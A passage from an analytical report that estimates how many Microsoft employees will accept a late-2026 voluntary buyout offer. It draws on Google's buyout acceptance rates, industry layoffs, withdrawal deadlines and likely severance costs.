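The two companies described their aims in similar terms. Jen Fitzpatrick, who ran Google's Core group of shared technical systems, wrote in a memo that the offer "isn't about reducing the number of people in Core", according to Search Engine Journal. She said Google would use the vacancies to let other employees move and grow. An acceptance rate of 3% to 5% suits that purpose because it opens some jobs without emptying any team.

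Microsoft's acceptance rate could be higher because Microsoft has not aimed its offer at people who are not excited about the work or are struggling in their jobs. Fitzpatrick, like Nick Fox, made that appeal, which may have discouraged others from accepting.

Google's buyouts are weak evidence for a claim about the whole industry, because other large technology companies have mostly laid people off instead of asking for volunteers. Meta chose layoffs in April 2026, and the Alphabet Workers Union (2026), which represents Google workers, contrasted Google's buyouts with repeated mass layoffs at Amazon. The 3% to 5% range is a reasonable starting point for Microsoft, but it may come largely from one company's experience in one year.

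Nine days after Microsoft's announcement, Google extended its buyout program abroad to employees in the five countries in the table's last row (Mion, 2026, *Google expands voluntary buyouts to 5 countries*). Mion linked the expansion to Alphabet's search for savings while it spends heavily on AI. Take-up in those countries would be a useful check on Microsoft's forecast, since Microsoft has also made its offer outside the United States.

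### What could push take-up above 5%

Fear of a later layoff is the most obvious reason to accept. Entrepreneur's *Google Is Handing Out Buyouts* quotes Rathod telling MarketWatch that employees should consider how likely a layoff is, and that a buyout can be the safer exit for those in high-risk areas of work. Of the Microsoft teams reportedly in the program, Xbox fits that description best because it has already said it will cut more jobs by June 2027.

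Worried employees in a single division could push the total above Microsoft's forecast. Suppose that 10,000 of the eligible employees work at Xbox and that 4% of the other 50,000, or 2,000 people, accept. If 10% of the Xbox staff accept, the total is 3,000, exactly Microsoft's limit. If 20% accept, the total is 4,000, or 6.7% of eligible employees.

Google's experience suggests that fear of layoffs has a limited effect on acceptance across a whole company. Outlook Business' *Google Lays Off Hundreds of Employees in Android, Pixel Units* (2025) reports that Google laid off hundreds of people in Platforms and Devices after the January 2025 offer there. Employees who received the June offer could therefore see that layoffs might follow a buyout, yet Cicconi reported that summer that no more than about 5% had accepted.

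She said that people were accepting because they wanted a career break, "sometimes to take care of family members". As an executive, she has reason to emphasize the happier cases, and people who leave out of fear may not tell their employer. But career breaks and family care are common enough to explain a few percent of employees accepting, even without fear of layoffs.

More than 2,800 Google workers signed a petition whose demands included voluntary buyouts before layoffs, according to the Alphabet Workers Union. The petition shows that they wanted the option of a buyout, but not that they intended to take one. Employees determined to stay can also support buyouts, because each colleague who volunteers to leave may make a layoff less likely. Microsoft's offer could likewise be popular with its staff even if few accept it.

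More employees would accept the offer if other companies were hiring freely, but technology companies had laid off about 92,000 people by late April 2026, according to Munis. Millward lists Intel, Oracle, Nutanix and Cisco among those that cut jobs in the weeks around Microsoft's announcement. These layoffs could push take-up in either direction, because they make employees more anxious about their own jobs but also make new ones harder to find, which discourages people from resigning.

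Employees may also expect another offer, since Microsoft made its second voluntary offer six months after its first and Coleman mentioned a possible annual program in July. Undecided employees lose less by waiting if a similar package is likely next year, so fewer may accept now.

### The position on 6 December 2026

US employees still had three days to decide, but the window for staff in India had reportedly closed. US employees could withdraw within seven days of signing, so someone who signed on 20 November could no longer do so, while someone who signed on 3 December had until 10 December.

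Microsoft had not said how many people had signed. Two days earlier, Devadasan (2026), in *Microsoft offers exit packages to 60,000 employees*, still relied on the October forecast that fewer than 3,000 would accept. Ingham, writing on 2 December, gives the charge for the spring program but not for the October offer. Microsoft had not announced a new company-wide layoff, though MK notes that it had not ruled one out.

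In the spring, Coleman published the acceptance figures a week after the withdrawal deadline. If Microsoft waits about as long this time, it would announce them shortly before Christmas, or in early January if it waits until people have left.

If Microsoft doesn't publish the number of acceptances, its December-quarter results, due in late January, may give an indirect indication. At the $75,000 per person assumed earlier for severance and benefits, 3,000 departures would cost $225 million, about 0.5% of Microsoft's operating income in the September quarter. Microsoft could easily leave a sum that small out of its presentation to investors. At the same rate, 18,000 departures would cost $1.35 billion, 50% more than the spring charge that Microsoft chose to disclose.
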